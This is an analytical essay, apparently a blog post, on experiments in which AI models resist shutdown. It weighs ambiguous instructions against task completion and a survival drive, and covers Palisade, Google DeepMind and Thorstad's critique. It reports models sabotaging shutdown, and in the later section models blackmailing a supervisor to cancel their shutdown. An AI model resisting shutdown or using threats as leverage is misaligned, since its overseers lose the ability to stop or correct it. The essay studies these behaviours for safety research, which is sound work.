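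Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive. The last row supports this, because a model that wanted to survive for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after finishing its task as before. Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the resistance to a drive to complete tasks, and say they never claimed it came from a wish to survive.

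How much models resist depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. Palisade's clarified instructions did not eliminate resistance, and they worked less well than Google DeepMind's even in Google DeepMind's version of the test. One difference is that Google DeepMind's instructions also told the model how to comply, which was to keep running the command.

One weakness of this design is that a model that ignored the shutdown message would get a perfect score, because complying only requires it to continue what it was already doing. Some of the less capable models may have complied only because they didn't come up with ways to interfere. The tests also cover only a small part of corrigibility in the narrow sense. They don't measure whether a model would repair a broken shutdown script, or persuade its operators not to use a working one.

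A perfect score in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, which would be far too high for an AI with thousands of opportunities to escape human control. Google DeepMind does not claim that its instructions would work in other settings, and expects that resistance could return if the test were modified.

### Competing readings of the experiments

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post thinks that "ambiguity" overlooks the main problem. In the commenter's view, the models recognise that avoiding shutdown helps them finish their task, and explicit instructions only outweigh that reasoning for now. Developers could add an instruction for each unwanted behaviour they think of, but an instruction about shutdown wouldn't stop a model from, say, reporting its user to the government. The commenter expects the reasoning to influence models more as developers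 train them on longer tasks.

One of the investigators replied that a model may avoid shutdown either because shutdown would stop it from finishing its current task or because training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself. The investigator thinks the first is enough to explain the results, but doesn't rule out the second. The critic sees no need for the distinction, since a model that concludes in each conversation that survival is useful would be just as dangerous as one with a lasting drive to survive.

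Their disagreement depends on how well people can control a model's goals through instructions. If the model takes its goal from its instructions, its operators can add a rule that accepting shutdown comes first. The investigator finds such a goal much less worrying than one that persists across conversations. In the experiments, the rule worked when the operators stated it clearly, and describing a corrigible goal in the prompt had a similar effect in Hudson's test with the monitor. But another participant doubted that a general instruction to obey the user's intentions would be enough, and the investigator agreed, because the model can't tell what the user intends in such an odd situation. An agent that was corrigible in the broad sense would treat this uncertainty as a reason to stop or ask. The failures in the second row of the table suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro often continued without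 asking.

Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to the model, being shut down before finishing is worth 2, and disobeying a clear instruction lowers the value of the outcome by 9. Evading shutdown is then worth 1, so the model complies. This is expected utility maximisation over histories, with a penalty for disobedience. If finishing the task were worth 30, evading shutdown would be worth 21 and the model would evade it. Google DeepMind made the consequences of shutdown more severe by warning the model that it would be wiped, which is the right test for a survival drive. If the motive is to finish the task, a better test would make the task more important, for example by having a patient's treatment depend on it.

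### Resistance without a task to finish

Some evidence is harder to explain as a conflict between shutdown and a task. Thorstad describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional company emails. It could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

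A commenter on Google DeepMind's post points to a variant in which the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would share their goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Their written reasoning included both appeals to self-preservation and doubts about the claim that the replacement shared their goals. The researchers could not tell how much of the behaviour came from each of three possible causes: a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion that the situation was a test. Unlike Google DeepMind's clarified prompts, this scenario did not include an instruction that accepting shutdown came first.

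Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He denies that this supports a prediction about catastrophes. In the maths experiment, continuing to work harmed nobody, so nothing indicated to the models that anything important depended on their stopping. He also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task, and points out that only Grok 4 kept resisting at a high rate after an instruction to comply.

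His last point is fair, but it applies only to the runs with such an instruction. Without one, three models from two developers resisted nearly every time, and operators won't always foresee the need for one. Google DeepMind acknowledges this risk for models that act as autonomous agents, because nobody can specify in advance what a model should do in every situation. It classes the risk as one of accidents, not of models pursuing their own agenda. Someone trying to stop an agent that has misunderstood its priorities may care less about that distinction than about whether the agent will let them stop it.
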